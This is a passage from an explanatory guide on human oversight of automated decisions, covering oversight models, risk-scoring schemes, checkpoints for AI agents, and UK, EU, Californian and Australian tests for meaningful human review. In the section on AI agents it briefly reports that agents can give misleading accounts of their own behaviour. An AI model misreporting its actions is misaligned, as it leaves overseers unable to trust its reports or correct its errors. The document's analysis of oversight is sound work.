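They also point out that a system can present a person with serious questions and then not use the answers. An insurer can test for this by running copies of the same claim and giving opposite answers to the system's questions. If the result never changes, the handler is only monitoring, regardless of the job description. A handler who could decide differently but sees only the score is also only monitoring, since a program could apply the same cut-off.

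After a long exchange, it is hard to tell whether the person or the system introduced an error, and Chiodo and colleagues think that even complete logs may not settle it. They still want endpoint action as a minimum in high-stakes uses, and ideally involved interaction. That recommendation seems too general. Checking a date of birth against an application form involves one question, and further exchanges would add nothing. Involved interaction is worth making errors harder to trace when the person has information the system lacks, such as which gaps in a work history a particular employer would mind.

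### Oversight above the single case

A reviewer who sees one case at a time can't see patterns across many cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides oversight into three layers. Real-time oversight corrects or stops single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight monitors many cases together and changes the system or the way people use it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, and can force changes that the other two layers have not made.

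In one example, an AI system transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100%. Poor audio causes transcription errors, which are worse for applicants whose first language isn't English and can lower their scores. When a hiring manager gets a warning about a bad transcript, they ignore the score and assess that applicant independently. A technician monitors how scores shift between groups of applicants, and a compliance officer judges whether a reported problem involves unfairness. Both can stop the scoring.

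The layers depend on one another. The manager might take a garbled transcript for a one-off, and the technician might see one group's scores fall without knowing why. Together they can trace the fall to the transcription, but only if the manager reports the bad transcript as well as working around it. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments record every time a person overrode the system and use those records to find faults.

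Extra layers can also weaken oversight. When Gaube and colleagues filled in their planning template for the hiring example, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the problem to the other. They also tried the template on air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. These exercises show that the template can expose gaps in a plan, but they did not test whether organisations that use it let fewer errors through.

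### How official schemes tie oversight to risk

Hong Kong's privacy regulator, the PCPD (2024), has the simplest scheme. Its *Artificial Intelligence* tells organisations to keep a person in the loop for high-risk systems and lets them leave people out of the loop where the risk is minimal or low. Between the two is "human-in-command", where people oversee the system and intervene when necessary, which most other writers call "on the loop". The PCPD's examples of higher-risk uses include assessing job applicants, judging creditworthiness and deciding who is eligible for welfare.

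The middle option has a loophole. The PCPD offers it where the risks are "non-negligible", but also where keeping a person in the loop "is not cost-effective or practicable". An organisation could use the second ground to take people out of welfare decisions because there are too many cases. The PCPD's general rule that high-risk systems should have a person in the loop counts against that reading. The PCPD also requires organisations to reduce the remaining risk as far as reasonably practicable, and accepts that risk only if the benefits significantly outweigh it.

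Canada's federal government calculates a score. Departments answer 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The percentage sets the impact level, and the level sets the safeguards. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in its 2023 version, specifies when a person must decide:

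| Level | Score | Typical effects of the decision | Human involvement (2023 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, reversible and brief | The system may decide alone |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, likely reversible and short-term | The system may decide alone |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | A person must make the final decision, with set points for intervention along the way |
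| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | Same as Level III |

The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The table gives the earlier wording, so a department should take the exact duty from the amended directive. Under the assessment tool's 2026 guidance, some requirements, including the extent of human involvement, still increase at higher levels. The government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the rules also cover systems that only assist an official who makes the final decision.

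A private organisation that borrows the questionnaire should watch for three weaknesses in its scoring. First, it adds points from different topics, so low scores elsewhere can offset a severe effect. A system with the maximum 52 points for impact and none for anything else would score 31%, which is Level II. No real system would score this way, but the example shows how much the level depends on matters other than harm. Second, a department that earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards gets 15% off its risk score. A system with 90 risk points would fall from 53% to 45%, which moves it from Level III to Level II. Under the 2023 wording, it would then no longer need a person to make the final decision. Third, under the guidance, departments should choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the correct one. For questions about risk, knowing less about a system therefore makes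 it look safer. An insurer should instead score unknown risks high.

Singapore's general framework of 2020 has organisations place a decision on a grid, with the probability of harm on one axis and its severity on the other, to help them choose how closely to involve people. Separating the two is useful because an average can hide the difference between a common small error and a rare, ruinous one. The grid shows that difference, so an organisation can have a person check for the ruinous error before a decision takes effect and let people correct the small one afterwards.

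### From the factors to a decision

The seven most important factors affect different parts of the choice. Reversibility and the time available determine whether a person has to act before the output takes effect. If the organisation can fully undo a mistake, a person on the loop may be enough. Severity and the error rate determine how long each check should take. Volume determines how many reviewers the organisation needs, but a large volume doesn't make each error less harmful.

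The first consideration is whether a person can judge the output at all, since a reviewer who can't tell correct outputs from incorrect ones adds only delay. Gaube and colleagues divide this into whether the overseer has the relevant information, notices it and interprets it correctly. The vulnerability of the people affected also matters, because the same error hurts vulnerable people more and they are often less able to complain. An organisation that waits for complaints will therefore underestimate its errors.

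| Factor | Minutes of a project meeting | Ranking job applicants | Stopping a welfare payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Usually small | Loss of a chance at a job | Missed rent, food or medicine |
| Reversibility | Easy until someone acts on the minutes | Hard once the job is filled | Back pay doesn't undo an eviction |
| Error rate | Easy to measure against recordings | Hard to measure, since few employers learn how rejected applicants would have done | Measurable by investigating a sample |
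| Time available | Days | Days or weeks | As long as the agency keeps paying |
| Volume | A few a week | Hundreds of applicants per job | Thousands of cases |
| Can a person judge it? | Yes, if they attended | Partly | Yes, with the file and the claimant's reply |
| Vulnerability | Usually low | Varies | High |

**Meeting minutes need a human in the loop, but only a light check.** Someone who attended should read the draft before it goes on file and correct the names, decisions and tasks. This is endpoint action, and it takes a few minutes. Hong Kong's scheme would probably allow the minutes to go out unread, but Australia's privacy regulator wants someone to be responsible for verifying personal information produced by AI, and minutes record who said what. A project meeting doesn't need a second reviewer. For a disciplinary hearing, where the minutes may lead to someone losing their job,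 the reader should compare every disputed passage with the recording.

**Ranking job applicants calls for a human in the loop, with involved interaction and systemic oversight.** If a tool ranks 400 applicants and the recruiter reads only the top 20, the recruiter can remove a weak candidate but won't see a strong one ranked 212th, so approving the shortlist is too weak a check. The recruiter should set the criteria before seeing the ranking, search for candidates independently, and read a random sample from the rest of the list. Someone else should compare selection rates between groups.

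The best evidence for this arrangement comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 jobs for which recruiters could consult or skip AI recommendations before searching a database of CVs. They measured fairness by comparing how often qualified men and women were selected. Recruiters working alone produced fairer lists than the AI system alone, and recruiters who first considered the recommendations and then searched for themselves produced the fairest lists. Jobindex's recruiters did substantial work themselves, viewing about 106 CVs per job on average.

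The recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, partly based on the job's industry and how hard the job seemed, so differences between the jobs may explain some of the result. The CVs also hid names, photos and gender. The study measured fairness by gender only, and Jobindex doesn't know who got hired. The study supports keeping recruiters actively searching, but it doesn't show that a recruiter who only approves an AI shortlist makes it fairer.

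**A person in the loop should decide from the evidence whether to stop a welfare payment.** If the agency's tool were as accurate as the insurer's fraud detector and fraud were equally rare, 73% of its flags would be wrong. Stopping payments automatically and correcting the mistakes later would leave hundreds of people without money they were owed. An officer should read the file, ask the claimant for an explanation and then decide. The payment should continue until then, so that the agency bears the expense of any backlog and the claimant can still pay rent. If the officers can't keep up, the agency should raise the threshold for a flag rather than shorten the reviews.

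The same agency can reasonably use much less oversight when the system's decision favours the claimant. A renewal that meets every written condition could be approved without anyone reading it, while staff check a sample for overpayments. Mistakes still cost public money, and the agency should not automatically recover overpayments from people who did nothing wrong. But human review delays valid claims, which also does harm.

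### When agents act faster than people can approve

All the arrangements described so far are harder to apply to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as email and databases. Suppose an insurer's agent handles 500 claims a day and takes 40 actions on each. Even if a handler spent only 10 seconds approving each action, which is too short to check it properly, the day's 20,000 approvals would take about 56 hours.

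Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe how people who face a stream of such requests develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve. Experienced programmers overseeing coding agents have taken an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, although agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that long use of automation erodes the skills that oversight needs. Their position paper draws on other people's studies, many of them about programming or older kinds of automation. It gives good reason to expect the same effects among claims handlers, but doesn't estimate how quickly they would appear.

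Researchers disagree about what to do instead. Mitchell and colleagues hold that people need to assess agents during operation, because testing can't cover every sequence of actions and reading the final output misses errors. They want tools that make people pause and think, and rotas that protect their attention. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of several interacting agents, which may need built-in restrictions before deployment. The two positions are compatible if the insurer treats human attention as limited. It should first take away any agent powers it can't supervise, then direct human attention to the few actions that matter.

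Singapore's current guidance takes this approach. On 22 January 2026, the country's digital ministry, MDDI, announced a framework for AI agents that builds on the 2020 one (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). According to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI*, organisations should limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and define "significant checkpoints" at which a person must give approval. Fintech News Singapore adds that the framework's developer, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, warns about people over-trusting systems that have worked well in the past.

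For the insurer, this could mean an agent that can read files and draft letters but can't delete records or release money. A handler approves refusals, payments and changes to bank details. At three minutes each, 200 of these a day would take 10 hours, which two handlers can manage. The request should show the consequence and the original evidence, because the agent's own summary of why a payment is fine is a poor substitute. For example, it could show "pay $4,200 to an account that changed yesterday" next to the claimant's letter asking for the change.

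Checkpoints for single actions can miss harm that builds up across many of them. Changing one address is routine, but changing 300 in an hour probably means something has gone wrong. The insurer can set the agent to pause when it passes a limit on the number or total value of its actions, and a person on the loop can then investigate. Handlers should also process some claims without the agent, so they still know what a normal claim looks like.

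### When the system is better than the reviewer

A reviewer can make an accurate system worse. The formulas for checking time assumed that reviewers never change a correct output, but real reviewers do. Suppose the insurer's tool gets 30 of 1,000 outputs wrong. A reviewer corrects 60% of the errors, which removes 18, but also changes 3% of the 970 correct outputs, which adds 29. There are now 41 errors instead of 30.

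If all errors are equally harmful, review reduces their number only when

error rate × share of errors corrected > (1 − error rate) × share of correct outputs wrongly changed

As a system becomes more accurate, its reviewer must wrongly change a smaller share of the correct outputs for review to reduce total errors. If the reviewer corrects 60% of the errors, that share must be below 6.7% when the system's error rate is 10%, and below 1.9% when the error rate is 3%.

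One response is to narrow the reviewer's job. A handler may be worse than the system at estimating the cost of a car repair from photographs, but can still see that the photographs show the wrong car. The insurer could require a handler who changes an estimate to point to evidence that the system lacked or misread. It would also need to measure how often handlers accept bad estimates and how often they change good ones, since counting only the mistakes they correct would make a harmful reviewer look useful.

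Sometimes it is better not to have a person oversee individual cases. Kaya and Bogers give the example of collision detection, where people react too slowly. Oversight then moves to the systemic layer, where specialists compare the system's results with what happened and can withdraw the system. This works only if someone can observe the outcomes. A repair estimate can be checked against the garage's bill, but if an applicant is rejected, nobody can check the prediction that they would have been a poor employee. Even a more accurate system may not be suited to deciding alone, because the person affected may have a legal right to human involvement or an explanation that isn't in the data.

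### The case for reviewing less

Even when reviewers do more good than harm, having them review everything may be a poor use of their time. Suppose a handler has 1,000 minutes for 1,000 claim summaries, and finding an error takes five minutes on average. Spending one minute on each summary would catch about 18% of the errors. In the insurer's sample, a tenth of the files contained handwritten letters, and those files held two-thirds of the errors. Spending ten minutes on each of those files and none on the rest would catch about 58%.

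The gain comes entirely from knowing where the errors are. Ten minutes on a randomly chosen tenth of the files would catch fewer than 9% of the errors. The insurer would also have to keep sampling the other 900 files in case errors became more common there. The approach suits summaries that help a handler find a letter, where a missed error does little damage, but not dates of birth that the insurer will use to identify people.

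Too many false alarms can also wear reviewers out. In April 2025 two men allegedly carried guns into the Melbourne Cricket Ground past AI scanners and the staff who searched people the scanners flagged. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that a high rate of false alarms may have left the staff tired and inclined to distrust the scanner. This is a conjecture about one incident, but it is consistent with the fact that so few people carry weapons into a sports ground that almost everyone a scanner flags there is unarmed.

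The last argument for less review is that the reviewer can end up taking the blame for the system's failures. In the Uber case the employee at the wheel faced criminal charges, although investigators also found a poor safety culture at the company. Researchers call a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. An organisation that adds a reviewer without enough time or power may reduce its own liability more than it reduces errors. It would be more honest to admit that the system decides alone and then ask whether that is acceptable.

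Limited human review is often enough when an error would be minor, reversible, and easy for the customer to notice and report. The case for more review is strongest where the harm is serious or the affected person is unlikely to know that an error occurred, as with a rejected applicant who never sees the ranking.

### When the organisation should not use the system

Suppose a vendor offers the insurer a tool that scores claimants' honesty from their tone of voice. A handler in the loop can listen to the call but cannot reliably tell whether the score is right. A supervisor on the loop can watch the totals but has little to compare them with, because the insurer seldom learns for certain who lied. Running the tool without oversight would be worse. The person in command has the only useful power here, and should decline to buy the tool.

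Human oversight can fail for practical reasons too. A welfare agency's officers may be able to judge a tool's flags well, but there may be so few officers that they can spend only 40 seconds on each flag. Hiring more officers or sending them fewer flags might fix that. If the agency can do neither, then in practice the tool stops people's payments by itself, even though an official's name is on the decision.

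The PCPD expects organisations to list uses that are too risky to allow, and to revise the list as the technology and safeguards change. A ban on one use doesn't have to cover the whole system. The welfare agency could use the same model to find people who seem to be receiving less than they are owed. A wrong flag would then waste some of an officer's time, but nobody would lose a payment because of it.

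## Meet the legal tests for meaningful human involvement

In the UK, the EU and California, a decision about a person can count as automated unless somebody takes a real part in it. An insurer can therefore involve a claims handler and still be making an automated decision in law. The organisation may then have to explain the decision, offer a way to challenge it or, in the EU, stop making decisions that way. Australia's privacy law doesn't make this distinction and applies whether a person or a program decides.

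*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a French law of January 1978, which barred courts from basing a decision that assessed someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. The EU adopted the principle in 1995 and later included it in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It is meant to keep a person answerable for decisions that change lives. An organisation that wants to avoid the extra duties might add an employee just to click "approve", so regulators and courts look at what the employee actually did.

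### United Kingdom: involvement before the decision applies

The UK GDPR used to allow solely automated decisions with significant effects only under a few exceptions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that rule with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The new rules do not apply to earlier decisions.

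Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, the use of software to evaluate or predict things about a person. The rules cover only significant decisions, meaning those with a legal or similarly significant effect.

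Article 22C requires four safeguards for a significant decision that is solely automated. The organisation must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. (Human intervention is a review after the decision, so offering it does not make the original decision any less automated.)

Article 22B restricts decisions that use special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity. The letters in an injury claim contain health data, so an insurer may let software alone refuse the claim only if the claimant has explicitly consented to the use of all the data behind the decision, or if a contract or the law calls for the decision and a substantial public interest condition also applies. For a stolen bicycle, the insurer can generally let software decide as long as it provides the four safeguards.

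Article 22D lets ministers make regulations, with Parliament's approval, specifying what does or does not count as meaningful involvement. An organisation that designs its reviews around today's test may therefore have to change them.

The same Act contains a much looser test for the intelligence services than for everybody else, who must have a person take part in the decision. The intelligence services' decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An override button could satisfy that test even if no one ever used it.

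#### What the regulator expects of the reviewer

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) published on 31 March, gives more detail, starting with what counts as a decision. A shop that accepts only certain payment cards has made the decision itself, and its software only applies the rule. When a lettings platform uses software to weigh a person's rental history, payments and behaviour and determine whether they may rent, the software makes the decision.

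Refusing a benefit has a legal effect. For similarly significant effects, the ICO points to areas such as employment, housing and the denial of insurance, and gives the example of freezing a bank account over suspected fraud. An insurer that delays a payment because of a fraud score should expect the rules to apply. If it can't tell which claimants the delay will seriously affect, the ICO wants it to provide the safeguards to all of them.

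The draft then gives five criteria for the person involved, who should:

- assess and review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

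The list is not exhaustive, and the reviewer should apply it to every decision about a person. The law firm Slaughter and May sees the greater emphasis on the reviewer's competence as one of the main changes from the earlier guidance.

Besides being competent, the reviewer has to be involved before the organisation applies the decision, while they can still change it. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's credit limit decisions count as solely automated because software sets the limits and a person looks at a case only if the customer complains.

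Designing the system does not count as involvement, because designers finish their work before any decision is made about a particular person. Entering the data is not enough if the software then decides. Spot checks are also insufficient, because the unchecked cases have no human involvement. The same reasoning rules out most human-on-the-loop oversight, where a person monitors the system and steps in only when something seems wrong.

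Rijo (2026) notes in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the ICO uses "must", "should" and "could" to separate legal requirements from good practice. In the draft, human involvement "must" be active and "must" come before the decision applies. An organisation "should" meet the five criteria and keep a record of how the person took part. Missing one criterion is therefore not automatically a breach, but the organisation would need a good explanation of why the involvement was still meaningful.

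In the draft's example of a review that passes, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the attendance data before deciding to issue a warning. This case is easy because anybody can understand a list of arrival times. A fraud score of 0.8 is harder to review, and the ICO warns that reviewers may struggle to explain or challenge the results of complex profiling. A handler who can't find out what produced the score would have trouble meeting the fourth and fifth criteria, however long they spent on the file.

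#### The guidance is still a draft

The ICO's consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026. In August, Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026) gave that summer as the expected date for the final version, but the ICO's own schedule gave "Winter 2026". On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described both its guidance on automated decisions and a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The regulator had changed its legal form on 30 September, when the Information Commission took over the ICO's functions, according to the DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

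The code will carry more weight than the guidance. Arnold & Porter, a law firm, notes that the regulator has had a duty to prepare the code since 12 May 2026 and doesn't expect it to take effect until 2027. Courts will then have to take it into account in relevant cases, and the regulator will have to consider it when enforcing the law. The regulator also plans to use evidence on AI agents that it collected in October and November, so the code may settle how the test applies to a system that takes 40 actions on a claim.

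An organisation designing its reviews now should follow the draft. The articles are already binding, and breaches can lead to fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### European Union: Article 22 and the point where the decision falls

The EU kept the stricter rule in GDPR Article 22, which covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. In 2017 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities read it as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains. Rijo notes that the European Commission later tried to change that reading. Article 22 exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest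 the decision.

The guidelines accept human involvement only if it is more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An organisation's data protection impact assessment, which analyses the risks before processing starts, should also record how much people are involved and at what stage. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the data protection authorities, endorsed these guidelines in May 2018.

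#### When the score is already the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives banks scores that predict whether people will repay. A bank refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. If SCHUFA had only supplied information and the bank had made the decision, Article 22 would not have applied to SCHUFA.

The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases". Treating the score as mere preparation would have left a gap in people's protection, because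 the bank that made the formal decision could not explain the score, and the agency that could explain it would have had no duty to do so under Article 22.

The ruling sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, but an organisation can measure how often its staff follow a tool's output. Suppose an insurer buys fraud scores from a vendor, and the insurer's claims handlers refuse 95% of flagged claims. If the scores come from the tool described earlier, only about 27% of the flags are right, so the handlers cannot be forming an independent view of each claim. The vendor's score is then arguably the decision. If so, Article 22 applies to the vendor as well as the insurer. UK courts are not bound by the ruling, which came after the UK left the EU, but they may take it into account.

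The court added in February 2025 that an organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data. If the organisation claims a trade secret, it can't refuse outright and must let the authority or court decide. An insurer that buys a scoring tool therefore needs a contract that requires the vendor to supply the explanation.

#### Reviewers who only confirm

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal issued two rulings concerning drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and said that specialist staff investigated such cases. A lower court had accepted this claim in 2021. The appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the staff's role was much more than symbolic, so it treated the decisions as solely automated and ordered Uber to explain them. In the Ola case, it ordered Ola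 to disclose information about automated processes that included fraud-probability scores and earnings profiles.

Having a review team did not help Uber, because the company could not prove what the team contributed. An insurer in the same position would need to show which files its handlers opened, what evidence they weighed and when they disagreed with the score. A written policy promising human review would not be enough.

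A later case against Uber involved no human review, in the regulator's view. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 over events between 2018 and 2022, after complaints from 171 French drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), published by CNIL, the French authority that worked on the case, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in deactivating accounts. Uber's system suspended drivers temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low ratings. Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) that the decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human."

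Uber disputes part of this. According to Euronext, the company says that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* confirms that Uber has appealed and that no court has yet given a final decision. If the fine stands, it will matter well beyond ride-hailing, because the authority treated even a temporary block as significant. Drivers lost their Uber income while blocked. A claimant waiting for money to replace a work van could make a similar argument about a payment on hold.

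### The AI Act: a system that people can oversee

The human oversight duty in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, whether or not a person makes the final decision, so adding a human reviewer does not remove it. The list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring, eligibility for public benefits, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. It does not mention insurance claims handling.

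Most of Article 14 is a duty on the provider, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor how it operates
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
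- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Deployers must also keep any automatically generated system logs they control for at least six months.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people at a distance from their faces or other biometric data. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. National or EU law can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate. Separate checks catch more false matches. If each checker wrongly confirms 30% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 9%. If the second checker sees the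 first one's answer and tends to agree, the figure will be closer to 30%.

Article 14 was due to apply in August 2026. Amendments adopted that year moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules. GDPR Article 22 already applies and will continue to apply after those dates.

### California: review the output and everything else that matters

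California's regulations put a definition of human involvement into binding law, whereas the UK's five criteria are still in draft guidance. They cover technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, the reviewer must meet three conditions:

- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision
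- review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

California's second condition is stricter than the ICO's fifth criterion, which concerns the data behind the decision. The reviewer in California must also consider relevant information that the system never received. A lender's employee who studies a credit score and the reasons for it, but ignores a letter explaining a missed payment, would not meet this condition.

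If the reviewer meets all three conditions, the technology falls outside these rules. Otherwise, a business that uses it for a significant decision must notify people beforehand, explain on request how it used the technology and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Significant decisions are those about lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment and healthcare. The state's privacy regulator finalised the rules in July 2025 and, according to Rijo, the duties apply from 1 January 2027.

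### Australia: accuracy and disclosure, whoever decides

Australian privacy law has no test for meaningful human involvement. The accuracy duty in Australian Privacy Principle 10 covers the information an organisation uses, and is the same whether an officer or a program makes the decision.

The disclosure duty that starts on 10 December 2026 also covers decisions that are only partly automated. It applies when (1) an organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making it, (2) the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests, and (3) the program uses personal information about that person.

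The privacy policy must then describe the kinds of personal information the programs use. It must also list the kinds of decisions that programs make alone, and the kinds in which a program does something substantially and directly related to the decision. Adding a human reviewer may move a decision from the first list to the second, but will seldom remove it from the policy. If reviewers approve decisions without real scrutiny, an organisation that puts those decisions in the second list risks misdescribing how it makes them.

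### The tests side by side

The UK entries below come mainly from the ICO's draft, and those for the GDPR mainly from the authorities' guidelines.

| | Timing | Authority | Competence | Information considered | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UK GDPR** | Before the decision applies to the person | Discretion and authority to alter it | Training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | Relevant data and factors behind the decision | How the person took part |
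| **EU GDPR** | While the outcome is still open | Authority to change it | Competence to change it | All relevant data | Degree and stage of involvement, in the impact assessment |
| **EU AI Act** | While the system is in use; before acting on a biometric match | Power to disregard, override, reverse or stop | Competence and training, including awareness of automation bias | Enough to interpret the output correctly | System logs, for at least six months |
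| **California** | When making or changing the decision | Authority to make or change it | Knowing how to interpret and use the output | The output and any other relevant information | None in the definition |
| **Australia** | No test in the law | No test in the law; the OAIC advises a power to overturn | No test in the law | Must be accurate, up to date, complete and relevant, so far as reasonable steps can ensure | Kinds of decisions and information, in the privacy policy |

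None of these tests sets a minimum review time or a share of errors the reviewer has to catch. An organisation can't pass by showing that each review took five minutes, but a review of a few seconds is strong evidence that nobody considered the relevant data.

### A recruiter who approves a ranking in eight seconds

An employer's AI tool ranks 400 applicants. The recruiter has had training and has full authority to change the ranking, but looks at the top 20 names for eight seconds, opens no CVs and clicks "approve". The software invites those 20 to interview and rejects the other 380.

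**In the UK, the rejections count as solely automated.** The recruiter acted in time and had the authority to change the result, but did not assess the applications or consider the data behind the ranking. The employer may still reject applicants this way if it gives them the four safeguards. However, if the tool used information about health or ethnicity, the rejections are unlawful unless they meet one of the special conditions. The employer's most likely mistake is offering no safeguards because it believes a person made the decisions. This mistake is common. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, reports that the ICO found many employers describing such tools as mere decision support.

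**In the EU, the employer needs an exception.** Under the authorities' guidelines, automated sifting may be necessary when a vacancy attracts tens of thousands of applications. A recruiter could read all 400 applications, so the argument for necessity is weak here. Consent is a poor alternative because applicants may not feel free to refuse. If an outside vendor produced the ranking, the vendor's scores may count as decisions under the SCHUFA ruling.

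The AI Act will add duties in December 2027, but it deals less directly with the recruiter's eight seconds. A provider could comply with Article 14 by building a clear display, a warning about automation bias and an override button, even if the recruiter ignored all three. The employer would be more exposed under Article 26, particularly if it gave the recruiter no time to use these features.

**In California, the recruiter fails the second condition** because they barely reviewed the output and looked at nothing else. From 1 January 2027, the employer must therefore give applicants notice and, on request, an explanation. The employer might not have to offer an opt-out, because the regulations exempt hiring tools used solely to assess an applicant's ability to do the job, provided the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

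**In Australia, the eight seconds hardly affect whether the employer must disclose.** The ranking either made the decision or was substantially and directly related to it, so the employer's privacy policy must cover it from 10 December 2026. The speed matters more to the accuracy duty. If the tool misread a CV and recorded ten years' experience as one, nobody did anything that could have caught the mistake, and the employer would have to point to other precautions.

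The employer could have the recruiter read every application before the rejections go out, which would take 20 hours at three minutes each. Reading the top 20 and a random 40 of the others would take three hours and would improve the shortlist, but by the ICO's reasoning the remaining 340 rejections would still be solely automated. A UK employer could provide the safeguards to those applicants, but an EU employer would need an exception for them. Either employer could also reduce the number of applications with a rule set by a person, such as requiring a driving licence for a driving job. Under the ICO's draft, software that applies such a rule isn't making a decision of its own.

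## Name the person who verifies and give that person authority

An employer that knows an eight-second review is not enough still has to assign someone to read the applications. "A human user" could describe several people in the same organisation with different powers.

### Who "the human" is

The insurer's fraud tool involves at least six roles. In a small firm one person may fill several of them.

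| Role | At the insurer | What they check | What they can overturn | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | The claims handler who receives the summary or score | The output, against the letters and forms | The output, before it goes on file | Answers to the employer; seldom liable to the claimant |
| Decision-maker | The senior handler who pays or refuses the claim | Whether the evidence supports the decision | The decision | Same as the user, though some public officials have duties of their own |
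| Second reviewer | A colleague who looks again at refusals | The first person's evidence and reasons | The decision, if the insurer's rules allow it | Same as the user |
| Manager answerable for the system | The head of claims | Error rates, complaints and staffing | Whether the tool stays in use | Answers to the board; some regulated industries add personal duties |
| Deployer | The insurer | Whether its staff and systems meet its duties | Any decision made in its name | Owes the claimant the duties in privacy law |
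| Provider | The software vendor | The system, before release | Its own software, but not the insurer's decisions | Has duties under its contract and the AI Act, and possibly under GDPR if its score is in effect the decision |

The handler is the natural person to verify a date of birth because they have the application form. The person who decides on a refusal should verify it themselves, because they can ignore what another checker finds.

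Sending a person information about a process does not give them control over it. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanwashing* that a colleague who keeps someone "in the loop" gives them information, whereas an engineer's control loop ends in an action. A supervisor who gets an email about every fraud score is in the loop only in the everyday sense.

Appointing a verifier does not transfer the insurer's legal duty to that person. Australian Privacy Principle 10 requires the organisation to take reasonable steps, and the OAIC lists a responsible human user among the measures an organisation should consider, so the handler is part of how the insurer meets its duty. If the handler misses a false date, the claimant complains about the insurer. The insurer may discipline a handler who did not do the job, and an employee who deliberately misuses someone's data may face legal penalties.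 But a job description that makes the handler "fully responsible for accuracy" doesn't bind the claimant, who never agreed to it.

### Lawyers who must check AI-produced citations

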